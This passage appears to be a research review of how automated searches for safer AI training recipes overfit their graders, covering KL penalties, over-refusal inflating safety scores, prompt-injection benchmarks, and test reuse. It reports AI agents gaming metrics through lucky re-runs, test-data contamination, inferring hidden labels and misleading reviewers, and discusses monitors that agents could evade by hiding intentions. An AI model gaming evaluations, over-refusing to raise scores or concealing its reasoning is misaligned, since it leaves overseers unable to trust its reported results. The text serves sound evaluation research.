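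Huang and colleagues changed one line of DPO, which needs no separate reward model, replacing log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy can then multiply a response's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

They tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the Pythia model's summaries to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

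| β | Passes through the data | DPO | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The two methods' best results are too close to separate, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. The chi-squared version does better when the coefficient β is too small or training goes on too long. This is partly because the same β restrains the model more in the chi-squared version, which stayed closer to the reference model. The test therefore shows that the chi-squared version is less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data.

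*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared KL and chi-squared weighting for choosing among responses, without training a model. The experiments drew up to 1,024 responses per prompt on mathematics, multiple-choice and general instruction tasks. Ordinary best-of-n and a softer version that uses the KL formula's exponential weights typically improved at first and then got worse as the number of candidates grew. Chi-squared weighting avoided the decline but stopped improving early.

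Hsu and colleagues' own method moves between the two weightings for each prompt, depending on how the scores are distributed near their maximum. It reached higher peaks than chi-squared weighting and avoided the later decline. They call a bounded score heavy-tailed when many responses score near the maximum, so their advice to be cautious with heavy tails is not evidence for or against Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

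The chi-squared penalty only partly protects against habits that incur little penalty. In the apology example with β = 0.1, it would limit the share of apologetic responses to 60% instead of 97%. With β = 0.05, every response would open with an apology.

### KL terms in the search for safer recipes

In the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the agents anchored 63% of their recipes to the starting model with a KL penalty or replayed data. They added these anchors to preserve general ability, not to limit exploitation of the safety graders.

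The study also includes an experiment that seems to show a large benefit from KL terms. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for recipes to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, but restricted the methods the agents could use. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, with any permitted data, the best recipe closed 4.5% of the headroom. When they could also use *KL self-distillation*, the best recipe closed 18.7%. The unrestricted search reached 26.4%.

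In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. In one version, a frozen copy of the model receives a question without the user's pressure. The model in training receives the same question with the pressure and learns to match the copy's word probabilities. The KL term measures the distance from those probabilities, so minimizing it changes the model's behavior under pressure. A KL penalty instead keeps the model close to its old behavior on the same prompt. The jump from 4.5% to 18.7% is therefore evidence for this training method, not for a KL penalty as protection against overoptimization.

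The evidence is also narrow, because the experiment covered one failure in one small model, with a single search for each set of restrictions. In other experiments on the same failure, the results of repeated searches varied by more than the 6- to 9-point differences between the sets of restrictions here. Chen and colleagues did not run the held-out benchmark or the conversational audit on this experiment's winners, so the percentages are search scores and don't show how well the improvement generalizes.

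### When the grader chooses the coefficient

The agents in that study could choose the strength of their anchors after reading earlier scores. Many ordinary sweeps also try several values of β and keep the one with the best score. A mathematical argument, rather than an experimental result, suggests that the penalty no longer limits the search independently when scores guide the choice of its strength.

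In the simplest case, the grader used for training also picks the winner, and every run reaches its optimal policy. As 1/β increases, the average score changes at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy. A variance can't be negative, so a smaller β never gives a lower average score, and the only remaining limit is the smallest value the developer includes in the sweep. Barring ties or noise in the scores, a sweep over β = 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03 will pick 0.03, and one that also includes zero will pick no penalty.

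The next table shows how true quality can fall behind the proxy score as KL divergence grows. The proxy score is set equal to d, the square root of the KL divergence, because OpenAI found that it was roughly linear in d. True quality follows the reinforcement learning law, d(1 − 0.5 log d), with illustrative coefficients.

| Final KL divergence | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 2.0 | 1.31 |
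| 9 nats | 3.0 | 1.35 |
| 25 nats | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| 64 nats | 8.0 | −0.32 |

The grader picks the model at 64 nats, which is worse than the starting model. If the developer had ruled out any model beyond 10 nats beforehand, the same grader would have picked the best of the four.

Real sweeps are less extreme. Training may stop before the optimum, a separate grader may pick the winner, and capability gates may reject badly damaged models, so the selected β may fall between the smallest and largest values tried. But it is still the value that scores best with the selecting grader, and if that grader shares blind spots with the one used in training, the selected β will tend to be too small.

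Fixing β in advance is not enough to limit how far a model moves from the reference model if the sweep varies other settings. Doubling the scale of the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, and a higher learning rate or longer training can also move the model farther. A KL budget limits the distance directly. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) analyzes this form of the problem, in which β is set so that the divergence equals a preset amount. In a sweep, the developer can measure each finished model's divergence on a common set of prompts and exclude any that exceed the budget.

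A KL budget limits how much some errors can grow, however many recipes the developer trains. If the error on the reference model's responses is normally distributed with standard deviation e, no policy within K nats of the reference model can raise the average error by more than e√(2K). With e = 5 points and K = 2, the limit is 10 points. The choice of test prompts can add further error by chance. A heavy-tailed error has no such limit, and Kwa and colleagues think capping the KL divergence would then probably leave true quality close to the reference model's.

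The developer still has to choose the KL budget, and the grader's scores can't show where true quality peaks. Human ratings of a few models at different KL distances could roughly locate that peak. The developer must then keep to the budget even when a recipe just outside it scores higher, because otherwise the grader's scores would determine the limit. Even a strict budget of 2 nats would leave room for the apology habit, which needed only 1.5 nats.

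## Agents that searched for safer models with one benchmark or one audit

A model can stay within a KL budget and still learn habits that raise its score without making it safer. The most direct evidence on whether real searches over recipes find such habits comes from the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents designed the recipes and read the scores. Most of its searches ranked recipes on three to five benchmarks together. A few ranked them on a single benchmark or a single conversational audit, so a recipe could win by suiting one test.

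### One benchmark for prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes. For example, an attacker might add a line to an email telling the assistant that summarizes it to forward the user's passwords. One team of agents tried to make Qwen3.5-2B ignore such instructions, and only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, counted toward the ranking. Chen and colleagues then retrained the model using the winning recipe's code and tested it more widely.

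| Benchmark | Counted in the search? | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the recipe fitted superficial features of one benchmark without fixing the underlying fault. The InjecAgent result, which they show in a chart but leave out of their discussion of the experiment, complicates that conclusion.

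Tensor Trust takes its prompts from an online game in which players attack each other's instructions. An extraction attack tries to make the model reveal a secret password, and a hijacking attack tries to make it grant access without the password. In both, the attacker types directly to the model. In Open Prompt Injection, the hostile instruction is inside a text the model is given to process, and in InjecAgent it is in the output of a tool that an AI agent has called. Both of these benchmarks test whether the model obeys instructions in third-party material. The winning recipe may have taught the model to ignore those instructions without teaching it to keep a secret from a hostile user.

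A less favorable explanation is that the model became less inclined to follow instructions in general. InjecAgent measures how often attacks fail, and an attack can fail because the model does very little. The instruction-following gate would have caught a collapse but not a moderate decline. One search on one small model is not enough to establish either explanation.

The study's main searches used InjecAgent as the held-out benchmark for prompt injection. A developer would have called this winner a success based on InjecAgent alone, but a failure based on Tensor Trust alone.

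### Three jailbreak benchmarks, one at a time

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks at a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents worked on Phi-4-mini, and the system scored each team's recipes on a different benchmark: HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT (a set of harmful requests as well as a grader). The agents proposed 1,188 recipes. The system trained and scored 453 of them, and 405 of those passed the gates for general ability and over-refusal.

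Every team made progress on its own benchmark. The median agent's best recipe closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 79.2% on StrongREJECT and 24.2% on JailbreakBench. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winner on three scores that had not counted in its search. But for each winner, one of these scores rose and two fell, and the mean change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero.

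That mean is hard to interpret. According to the web version of the study, also by Chen and colleagues, one of the three scores is the share of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts that the model answers. If a recipe made the model refuse more requests of every kind, its scores on harmful prompts would rise and its score on harmless ones would fall. The mean could then be near zero even though the refusals had carried over.

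The direction of the changes is more informative. Two of the three scores fell for every winner, so at least one of the other two jailbreak scores must have fallen too. Some of these falls may be noise, but none of the three winners improved on all the jailbreak tests.

### Why refusing more raises the score

Suppose an untrained model responds safely to a fraction b of harmful prompts. A recipe then makes it refuse, at random, a fraction q of the requests it would previously have answered, whether harmful or not. Harmful answers fall from 1 − b to (1 − b)(1 − q), so

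headroom closed = (1 − b)q / (1 − b) = q

A model that refuses half of everything it used to answer closes half of the headroom, whatever its starting score, although it has learned nothing about which requests are harmful. It also answers half as many harmless requests, but a benchmark that includes only harmful prompts doesn't measure that drop. Getting the same score without over-refusal is much harder, because the model has to recognize harmful requests that an attacker has disguised.

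The rejected recipes show how large this gain can be. Recipes that failed the over-refusal gate closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 28.6% and 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the gate required 58%. The figures for rejected recipes come from a small group, since all the gates together rejected 48 of the 453 scored recipes, but even one such recipe can lead a sweep to select the wrong winner.

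Chen and colleagues don't report the same pattern for JailbreakBench. They call its score "joint", which suggests that it counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If so, refusing everything would raise the score much less there, which may be why the agents made the least progress on it.

A gate reduces the gain from indiscriminate refusal but doesn't eliminate it. If the untrained model answered 70% of the harmless prompts, a recipe could make it refuse 17% of those and still reach the required 58%. Random refusal at that rate would by itself close 17% of the headroom.

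Models can be made to refuse more without changing their weights. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) did this by filling the conversation history with harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal. Models then reached safety rates of 90% to 99% on the safety benchmark SODA, but they became less useful at ordinary tasks. The gains were smaller on another benchmark, ASB, where several models barely improved.

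Adding ordinary ability tests to the score only partly guards against over-refusal. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) searches for the best way to blend eight fine-tuned models into one. It ranks blends by the plain average of five scores, for instruction-following, mathematics, coding, translation and safety (measured by HarmBench). A blend that refused everything would do terribly on the other four. But a blend that refused only requests that sound dangerous could gain on HarmBench without losing points elsewhere, because a grade-school math problem never sounds dangerous. This kind of over-refusal shows up only when the model is tested on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

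### A week of searching against one audit

The study's largest searches scored models with the Petri audit instead of safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues set twelve agents to work for seven days on the open model GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each agent had eight H100 GPUs. Every trained model went through 548 audit conversations, and the judge model rated ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, misinformation and help with harmful projects ("harmful uplift"). Benchmarks for all ten would have required 30 to 50 evaluations per model.

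The usual geometric mean would have given a score of zero to any recipe that left one of the ten unchanged. The researchers replaced it with

score = (m/10) × geometric mean of headroom closed on the m dimensions that improved

and expressed the result as a percentage. A recipe that improves a single dimension can therefore get at most a tenth of what it closed there.

This formula is also flawed, because a small gain on one more dimension can lower the score. If nine dimensions each close 50% of their headroom and the tenth doesn't improve, the score is 0.9 × 50, or 45. If the tenth closes 1%, the score drops to about 34, because the geometric mean now includes that small gain. Improving the tenth dimension raises the score only if its gain is at least about 35% as large as the gains on the others. The agents don't seem to have exploited this, since nine of the ten best accepted recipes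 for the 32B model improved all ten dimensions.

The researchers set an over-refusal gate in advance. The judge rated each conversation for over-refusal from 1 (no refusal, or a justified one) to 10 (refusing a completely harmless request). A recipe failed if its interval lay entirely above the upper end of the untrained model's 95% interval.

| | Score | Over-refusal rating (95% interval) | Gate line |
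|---|---|---|---|
| 32B winner | 21.61 | 1.047 (1.024–1.071) | 1.024 |
| 32B, highest-scoring rejected recipe | 48.02 | 1.871 (1.719–2.028) | 1.024 |
| 72B winner | 38.66 | 1.015 (1.004–1.030) | 1.005 |
| 72B, best recipe rejected only for over-refusal | 42.81 | 1.034 (1.011–1.061) | 1.005 |

On the 32B model, the gates rejected 73 of 340 recipes. Over-refusal was a reason in 69 of these cases and the only reason in 63. Every recipe that scored between the winner and the best rejected recipe failed the over-refusal gate. Without that gate, the search would have picked a model with more than twice the winner's score. The judge's instructions reserve a rating of 5 for excessive caution about a request with both harmful and harmless uses. If every unnecessary refusal received a 5, the rejected model's rating of 1.871 would mean that it over-refused in about 22% of the conversations.

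The rejected model did better than the winner on nine of the ten dimensions, all except child safety. It closed 43.2% of the headroom on harmful uplift, compared with 9.4% for the winner, and 64.5% on sycophancy, compared with 16.7%. The gap on misinformation was much smaller (17.8% against 11.8%). Refusing can improve many ratings together because Petri's judge scores the worst behavior anywhere in a conversation, and a model that refuses early and keeps refusing produces little that could be rated as flattery, deception or dangerous instructions.

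Refusals may not have produced all of the extra score. Training harder against harmful behavior may make a model both safer and too cautious, and the experiment can't separate these effects, so some of the 48.02 may be real safety that the winner lacks. The researchers could check this by comparing the two models only on conversations in which neither refused, though the remaining conversations might not be comparable.

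The 72B search gave a similar result, but the gain from over-refusal alone was smaller. The gates rejected 90 of 227 recipes, 84 of them at least partly for over-refusal. Twelve rejected recipes outscored the winner, and all 12 failed the over-refusal gate. The four highest scores, up to 54.42, came from models that had also lost too much ability in grade-school math. Among recipes rejected for over-refusal alone, the best scored only about 4 points above the winner.

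Even the accepted gains were measured on the same audit that guided the search. The mean harm rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the 32B model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the 72B model, but Chen and colleagues report no separate test of either winner. The same caution applies to a shorter search they ran on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher. The best of more than 50 solutions closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the 65% is the highest of many noisy scores, the real difference is probably somewhat larger than 7 points.

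### Why winners gather at the edge of a gate

Both winners barely passed the over-refusal gate. The lower end of the 32B winner's interval equals the threshold to three decimal places, and the 72B winner cleared its threshold by 0.001.

If allowing a little more over-refusal raises the score, any recipe inside the over-refusal limit could score higher by moving toward it, so a search should be expected to end at the limit. Agents that read their scores and adjust the next recipe will tend to move that way even if none of them intends to make the model refuse more. In the 72B search, the agents found the winning recipe 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 recipes that followed both scored higher and passed.

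Models that refuse too often can also pass the gate by chance. Suppose a gate tests each model on 100 harmless prompts and rejects it if it refuses more than five. A model whose true refusal rate is 8% passes about 18% of the time. If a sweep contains ten such models, at least one passes 86% of the time. If over-refusal also raises their safety scores above those of recipes that don't over-refuse, the sweep then selects a model that passed by chance. The measured refusal rate of a winner near the limit is therefore probably too low, for the same reason that its measured safety score is probably too high.

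The outcome of the 72B search depended on a few conversations. The average ratings of the winner and the rejected recipe that scored 42.81 differed by 0.019. Over 548 conversations, that is about 10 rating points, the equivalent of two or three refusals rated 5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge real measurement noise in the winner's verdict.

The gate was also more lenient than Chen and colleagues' description, which says it prevents a model from refusing harmless requests measurably more than the model it started from. It rejects a recipe only if the two 95% intervals don't overlap, but two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. On the 32B model, the winner's rating exceeds the untrained model's by 0.036. The margins of error on the sides of the intervals that face each other are 0.023 and 0.013, which combine to √(0.023² + 0.013²), or about 0.026. On the 72B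 model, the difference is 0.013 and the combined margin is about 0.011. By this rough test, both winners refuse harmless requests slightly but measurably more than the models they started from.

The same leniency affected the general-ability gate in the study's ten main searches. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell for all ten reported winners. Five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12.0 points, just inside the gate's threshold of roughly 11 to 13 points. All five exceed the threshold of an ordinary test of the difference between two scores, which is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 8 to 9 points. Passing the gate therefore doesn't show that instruction-following was unchanged, and in at least half of these models it had declined.

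A stricter threshold would help with leniency, and retesting the leading recipes on fresh prompts would help with luck. The winning recipes would still be close to the over-refusal limit, so the developer has to set that limit at a level they are willing to accept in the final model.

### When the gate uses the same judge

The over-refusal gate in the Petri searches had another weakness, because its ratings came from the same judge and the same conversations as the safety score. If a model answers sensitive but legitimate questions with vague generalities, the judge finds no harm and the safety score rises. The judge may also find no refusal, because the model never declines, and then the recipe passes the gate even though the user has learned nothing. If two independent graders each missed 20% of such replies, both would miss only 4%, whereas one judge that makes the same mistake in both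 roles would miss the full 20%.

The conversations also gave the models few opportunities to over-refuse. They were adversarial, so many refusals were justified, and both untrained models had over-refusal ratings very close to the minimum of 1. A recipe could make a model much too cautious about everyday medical or legal questions, for example, without affecting the gate much. A separate set of harmless prompts, as in the jailbreak searches, would test that directly.

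Another gate was meant to reject models that behave well only because they recognize the audit. The judge rated how clearly a model showed that it knew it was being tested, with the highest rating reserved for a model that says so unprompted and explains how it knows. Both untrained models scored at or near the minimum of 1. A model that recognized the test but never mentioned it would score just as low, so the gate detects only awareness that the model expresses.

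Gates that use fixed rules, such as the math and coherence gates, don't share the judge's mistakes. They miss some problems too, but a reply that the judge scores wrongly is no more likely to be scored wrongly by a program that checks the last number in a math solution. In the 72B search, the math gate contributed to 24 of the 90 rejections.

### Format, grader or narrow skill

When a recipe scores best on one benchmark but does poorly on others, the model may have overfit to the prompt format, exploited the grader, or learned a real but narrow skill.

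A model fits the format when it responds to surface features of the benchmark's prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that fine-tuning against prompt injection often causes this. The fine-tuned models rejected tasks placed at the end of a prompt as much as 90% of the time, compared with less than 10% before. Adding a single token common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while comparable tokens not associated with attacks had no such effect.

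A model exploits the grader when its responses get higher scores without being better. It has learned a narrow skill when it does resist one kind of attack but is no better at resisting others.

| Explanation | Accurate new grader, same responses | Same attack in a new format | Different kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted the format | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Exploited the grader | Gain disappears | Depends on the grader | Depends on the grader |
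| Learned a narrow skill | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |

Over-refusal doesn't belong in any of these rows, because a grader is correct to count the refusal of a harmful request as safe. The error is in the benchmark, which leaves out the harmless requests needed to detect over-refusal.

A narrow learned skill best explains the prompt injection results. The gain carried over from Open Prompt Injection to InjecAgent, which has a different format, but disappeared on Tensor Trust, which uses a different kind of attack. If the model had only learned the first benchmark's format, the gain would not have carried over to InjecAgent. It probably wouldn't have carried over if the model had only exploited one scorer's mistakes either, unless both scorers make the same mistake. The model may instead have become reluctant to follow instructions in general, and testing whether it still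 completes legitimate tool tasks would help rule this out.

The jailbreak results can't separate the explanations, because the benchmarks differ in their requests, attacks and graders, and moving a winner from one to another changes all three. A more informative test would have people or a different grader rescore the winner's responses to its own benchmark. The researchers could then present the same harmful requests with a different kind of jailbreak, to change the attack but not the topic.

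The agents' logs can provide other evidence. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on case studies by the Arcadia Impact alignment team, describes a run in which an AI worker spent part of its time gaming the metric. The human researcher knew the task well but missed the gaming, and the team discovered it only by analyzing the logs. Logs can reveal an agent's intentions, but a recipe can also exploit a grader without any agent planning it. In that case, only the model's responses can show the exploit.

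## Selecting on a test compared with training on it

A simple calculation shows that a search agent selecting models by a score can get quite different results from a training algorithm optimizing the same score directly.

Suppose 10% of the recipes a developer might try produce a good model, and a safety test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. The developer picks recipes at random, training and testing a model from each, until one passes. Out of 1,000 recipes, 100 produce good models, of which 90 pass. The other 900 produce bad models, of which 90 also pass. The first model to pass therefore has a 50% chance of being good.

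Suppose the developer instead changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. If every bad model that fails has weights very close to those of a bad model that passes, training can remove the penalty with a tiny change to the weights that leaves the model bad. Nearly every model then passes, but still only 10% are good.

The 10% is plausible but not proven, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, and it doesn't fall as the developer tries more recipes, because the first model to pass is a random draw from all the models that would pass.

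A pass mark is less likely than keeping the highest score to select a recipe that exploits a blind spot. In an earlier example, 1% of recipes exploited a blind spot and outscored all the others, and a sweep of 64 had a 47% chance of selecting one. If those recipes are among the bad ones that pass here, they make up 10 of the 180 passing models, so the first model to pass has a 6% chance of being one of them. But a pass mark also ignores real differences in quality among the models that pass.

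### Recipes that fail together

The calculation treats each recipe as an independent draw with a known 10% chance of success. Real recipes often share an idea, a starting model and a literature review, so they may all succeed or all fail.

Suppose the problem has a 20% chance of being easy, in which case half of the recipes work, and an 80% chance of being hard, in which case none work. A random recipe still has a 10% chance of producing a good model, and if the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being good. But each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has only about a 6% chance of being good. A developer who always continues until a model passes ends up with a good one 18% of the time.

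The agents in the August 2026 study tended to converge on similar recipes, so a long list of their recipes contains far fewer independent ideas than entries. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the recipes for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used preference optimization.

The base rate may also be lower, and the test weaker, than in the example. If 1% of recipes are good and a good model is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being good. Selecting on the test doubles the odds of getting a good model, but the developer would still almost certainly deploy a bad one.

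### Searches that learn from past scores

Unlike blind resampling, most real searches use past scores to choose the next recipe. This can raise the share of bad models that pass, even if no training objective includes the test. In the next table, 10% of models are still good and 90% of those pass.

| Bad models that pass | Chance that a passing model is good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 29% |
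| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

If feedback raises the bad models' pass rate from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing model is good falls from 50% to about 17%. If the bad models' pass rate reaches 90%, the test no longer separates good models from bad ones, just as in the example of training on the test.

Feedback can also lead the search to better recipes. Bayes' rule shows how the two effects combine:

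odds that a passing model is good = (good models' pass rate / bad models' pass rate) × odds that a model is good before the test

With the bad models' pass rate at 50%, the first factor is 1.8 instead of 9. To keep the final chance at 50%, the search would have to raise the share of good models from 10% to about 36%. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) makes a related distinction between an automated research system's ability to propose good candidates and its evaluator's ability to score them faithfully. Better candidates can hide less faithful scoring, because both raise the number of models that pass.

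The developer sees only the overall pass rate, which is 18% in the original example. If feedback raises the bad models' pass rate to 50%, the overall rate rises to 54%. It would also rise to 54% if the test stayed equally accurate and the share of good models rose to 55%. People would have to examine some of the passing models to tell these cases apart.

### When training on the test is better

The same formula shows that keeping a test out of training isn't always best. Training on the test may make it less informative but produce enough good models to compensate. If it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, then even if every model passed, 60% of those passing would be good, compared with 50% from blind resampling.

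This could happen if the test is hard to fake early in training. A model that can't yet game the test might learn the intended behavior and keep it as it becomes more capable. Saving the test for the end would miss that opportunity, and by then a capable bad model might pass easily. Experiments would be needed to find out whether early training has this lasting effect, since it can't be determined from the calculation.

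Cost matters too. With an 18% pass rate, three randomly chosen recipes all fail 55% of the time. A company training one very expensive model might not be able to afford three attempts, let alone the five or six it takes on average to get a pass. Cost matters less for short fine-tuning runs like those in Chen and colleagues' searches.

A developer can also test small trial runs to learn which kinds of recipes tend to work, and use that to design the final recipe. This makes better use of failures than discarding each failed model and trying another recipe at random. However, the final recipe now depends on the test, so passing the same test is weaker evidence than it would be for a recipe chosen at random.

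In the worst case, bad models pass more often than good ones. Suppose models pass a test if they report few mistakes of their own. A mostly good model may honestly report its minor faults and fail, while a deceptive model reports none and passes. Selecting on that test would then be worse than deploying the first model trained.

### A search with unlimited submissions

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a search in which agents could request as many scores as they liked. The task was to train a stronger model, with 4 billion parameters, using labels from a weaker one with 0.5 billion. In the main experiment, the models had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

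The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model)

A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the true labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

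The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions and read the scores without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also inferred some hidden labels from changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted the exploits, and the agents found others after each patch.

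Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of searching. With looser, more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

On mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found shortcuts in the data. For example, the most common answer to a math problem was often correct, so a model could label solutions well without checking the reasoning. Recipes that used such shortcuts also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, which contained harder problems or problems from another source. The researchers had constructed the training and test sets in the same way, so shortcuts created by that construction could work on both, even when the test problems looked very different.

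Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit, and some of the progress there was real. They tested two of the discovered methods on the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes only to the settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both tasks. The other relied on the strong model's initial predictions, and it worked on mathematics but not on coding, where those predictions were much weaker.

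Wen and colleagues also tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, within the noise. This method had scored 0.78 in the original search, so the trial wasn't a direct test of the winning method, which scored 0.97. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to compare two responses. The trial gives no evidence of a benefit at that scale, but it doesn't show that the original gain was an artifact.

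### Lucky re-runs and training on test data

Chen and colleagues' later study was stricter, because agents had to submit model weights instead of predictions. After each run, a monitor split the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, into chunks and rated each one from 1 to 5 for suspiciousness. If any chunk was rated 4 or 5, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the full log.

The monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 recipes, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, agents re-ran the same recipe in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer of their proposals. Some cases belong to more than one category. Only one flagged recipe reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky re-run of a recipe that already worked, and none of the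 study's reported winners was flagged.

The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to evade it, and an agent that didn't write down its intentions would be harder to catch. The figure is also a poor measure of how much luck affected the leaderboard. The rules forbid training the same recipe twice to get a better score, but an agent can get nearly the same extra chance of a lucky result by training two almost identical recipes, which is allowed.

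Agents with more freedom broke the rules more directly. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one GPU, internet access and ten hours to raise a small base model's score on a named benchmark. The rules prohibited training on the benchmark's test data, and the agents' logs showed that they generally understood this. Even so, an audit by a language model found 23 cases of contamination (test material in the training data) among five of the agents.

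Some agents copied the test questions. Others studied the questions their model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. One agent often used test data from a file labeled as training data, apparently without noticing. Training on test data by accident inflates the score as much as doing it deliberately.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2%, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit a test. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. The benchmark gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, so detected cheating did not put Opus first. The audit may have missed some cheating or flagged runs that had none.

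*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) provides some evidence of a wider trend. Across five agent benchmarks, rule violations generally became more common with successive models, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The increase wasn't steady, and the rates also depended on how easy each benchmark was to exploit.

Better rules and separate data can reduce gaming of a test. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), in which agents wrote and improved software for Quran recitation data, warns that reporting only one score favors whichever agent is more willing to game it. Telling the agents in one paragraph that a held-out set existed stopped them from memorizing answers, and a gap in raw scores that had looked decisive disappeared. The agents' programs still differed in how well they handled rare events.

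Liu and colleagues say their recipe searches include safeguards because of the behavior that Rank and colleagues found. They prohibit agents from putting benchmark material, or altered versions of it, into the training data. Their system also records a digital fingerprint of every data source so that anyone can check what each model trained on.

### Why repeated scores can mislead

Even if every agent follows the rules, repeated scoring gradually reveals information about the hidden test set. Statisticians call this *adaptive reuse* because each new candidate depends on earlier results from the same data. *AIRA_2* (2026) identifies it as one cause of overfitting by research agents, which often use the same validation set to guide the search and to pick the winner.

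If a developer fixes k candidates before seeing any scores, the largest chance error on n test items grows roughly like √(log k / n). If the developer uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, the error can grow like √(k/n). Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by about 1.7 and the second by 10.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the faster growth with a competition on yes-or-no questions. A competitor submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote strengthens that agreement, so the combined list scores well. The competitor has still learned nothing about the subject, and the combined list is right half the time on new questions.

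A search over recipes has less direct control over individual answers, so it should usually overfit more slowly than this. But the example shows that hiding the test questions isn't enough if the scores reveal too much.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, where higher scores are better.

1. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as 2 points, and scores the first submission on the hidden test set. It returns that score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
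2. It scores each later submission on the same test set and compares the result with the last released score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than one step, the evaluator rounds it and releases it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it returns the old best score again.

The table shows five submissions with a step of 2 points.

| Submission | Hidden score | Score the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
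| 1 | 60.4 | 60 |
| 2 | 61.7 | 60 |
| 3 | 63.1 | 64 |
| 4 | 65.2 | 64 |
| 5 | 66.9 | 66 |

The agent can't tell how close the second and fourth submissions came, so it can't build on small differences that may be chance. The released score can rise only a limited number of times between 0 and 100, which limits the number of possible feedback sequences. An adaptive agent can submit only the models that those sequences would lead it to. The proof therefore bounds the chance error for all these models together, as if the agent had fixed them in advance.

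With a suitable step size, the error in the best score is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions k, but also shrinks slowly as the test set size n grows. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can get the error below roughly √(log k / n), even when the candidates are fixed beforehand.

Choosing the step size in advance can be difficult, so the Ladder also has a version that adjusts it. In that version, a submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference, computed item by item. If two recipes get different verdicts on 40 of 200 prompts, the new recipe has to win at least 24 of those 40 to count as an improvement. This is a weak requirement, with roughly a 15% chance of a false improvement in a single test, but it prevents an agent from reacting to every small change.

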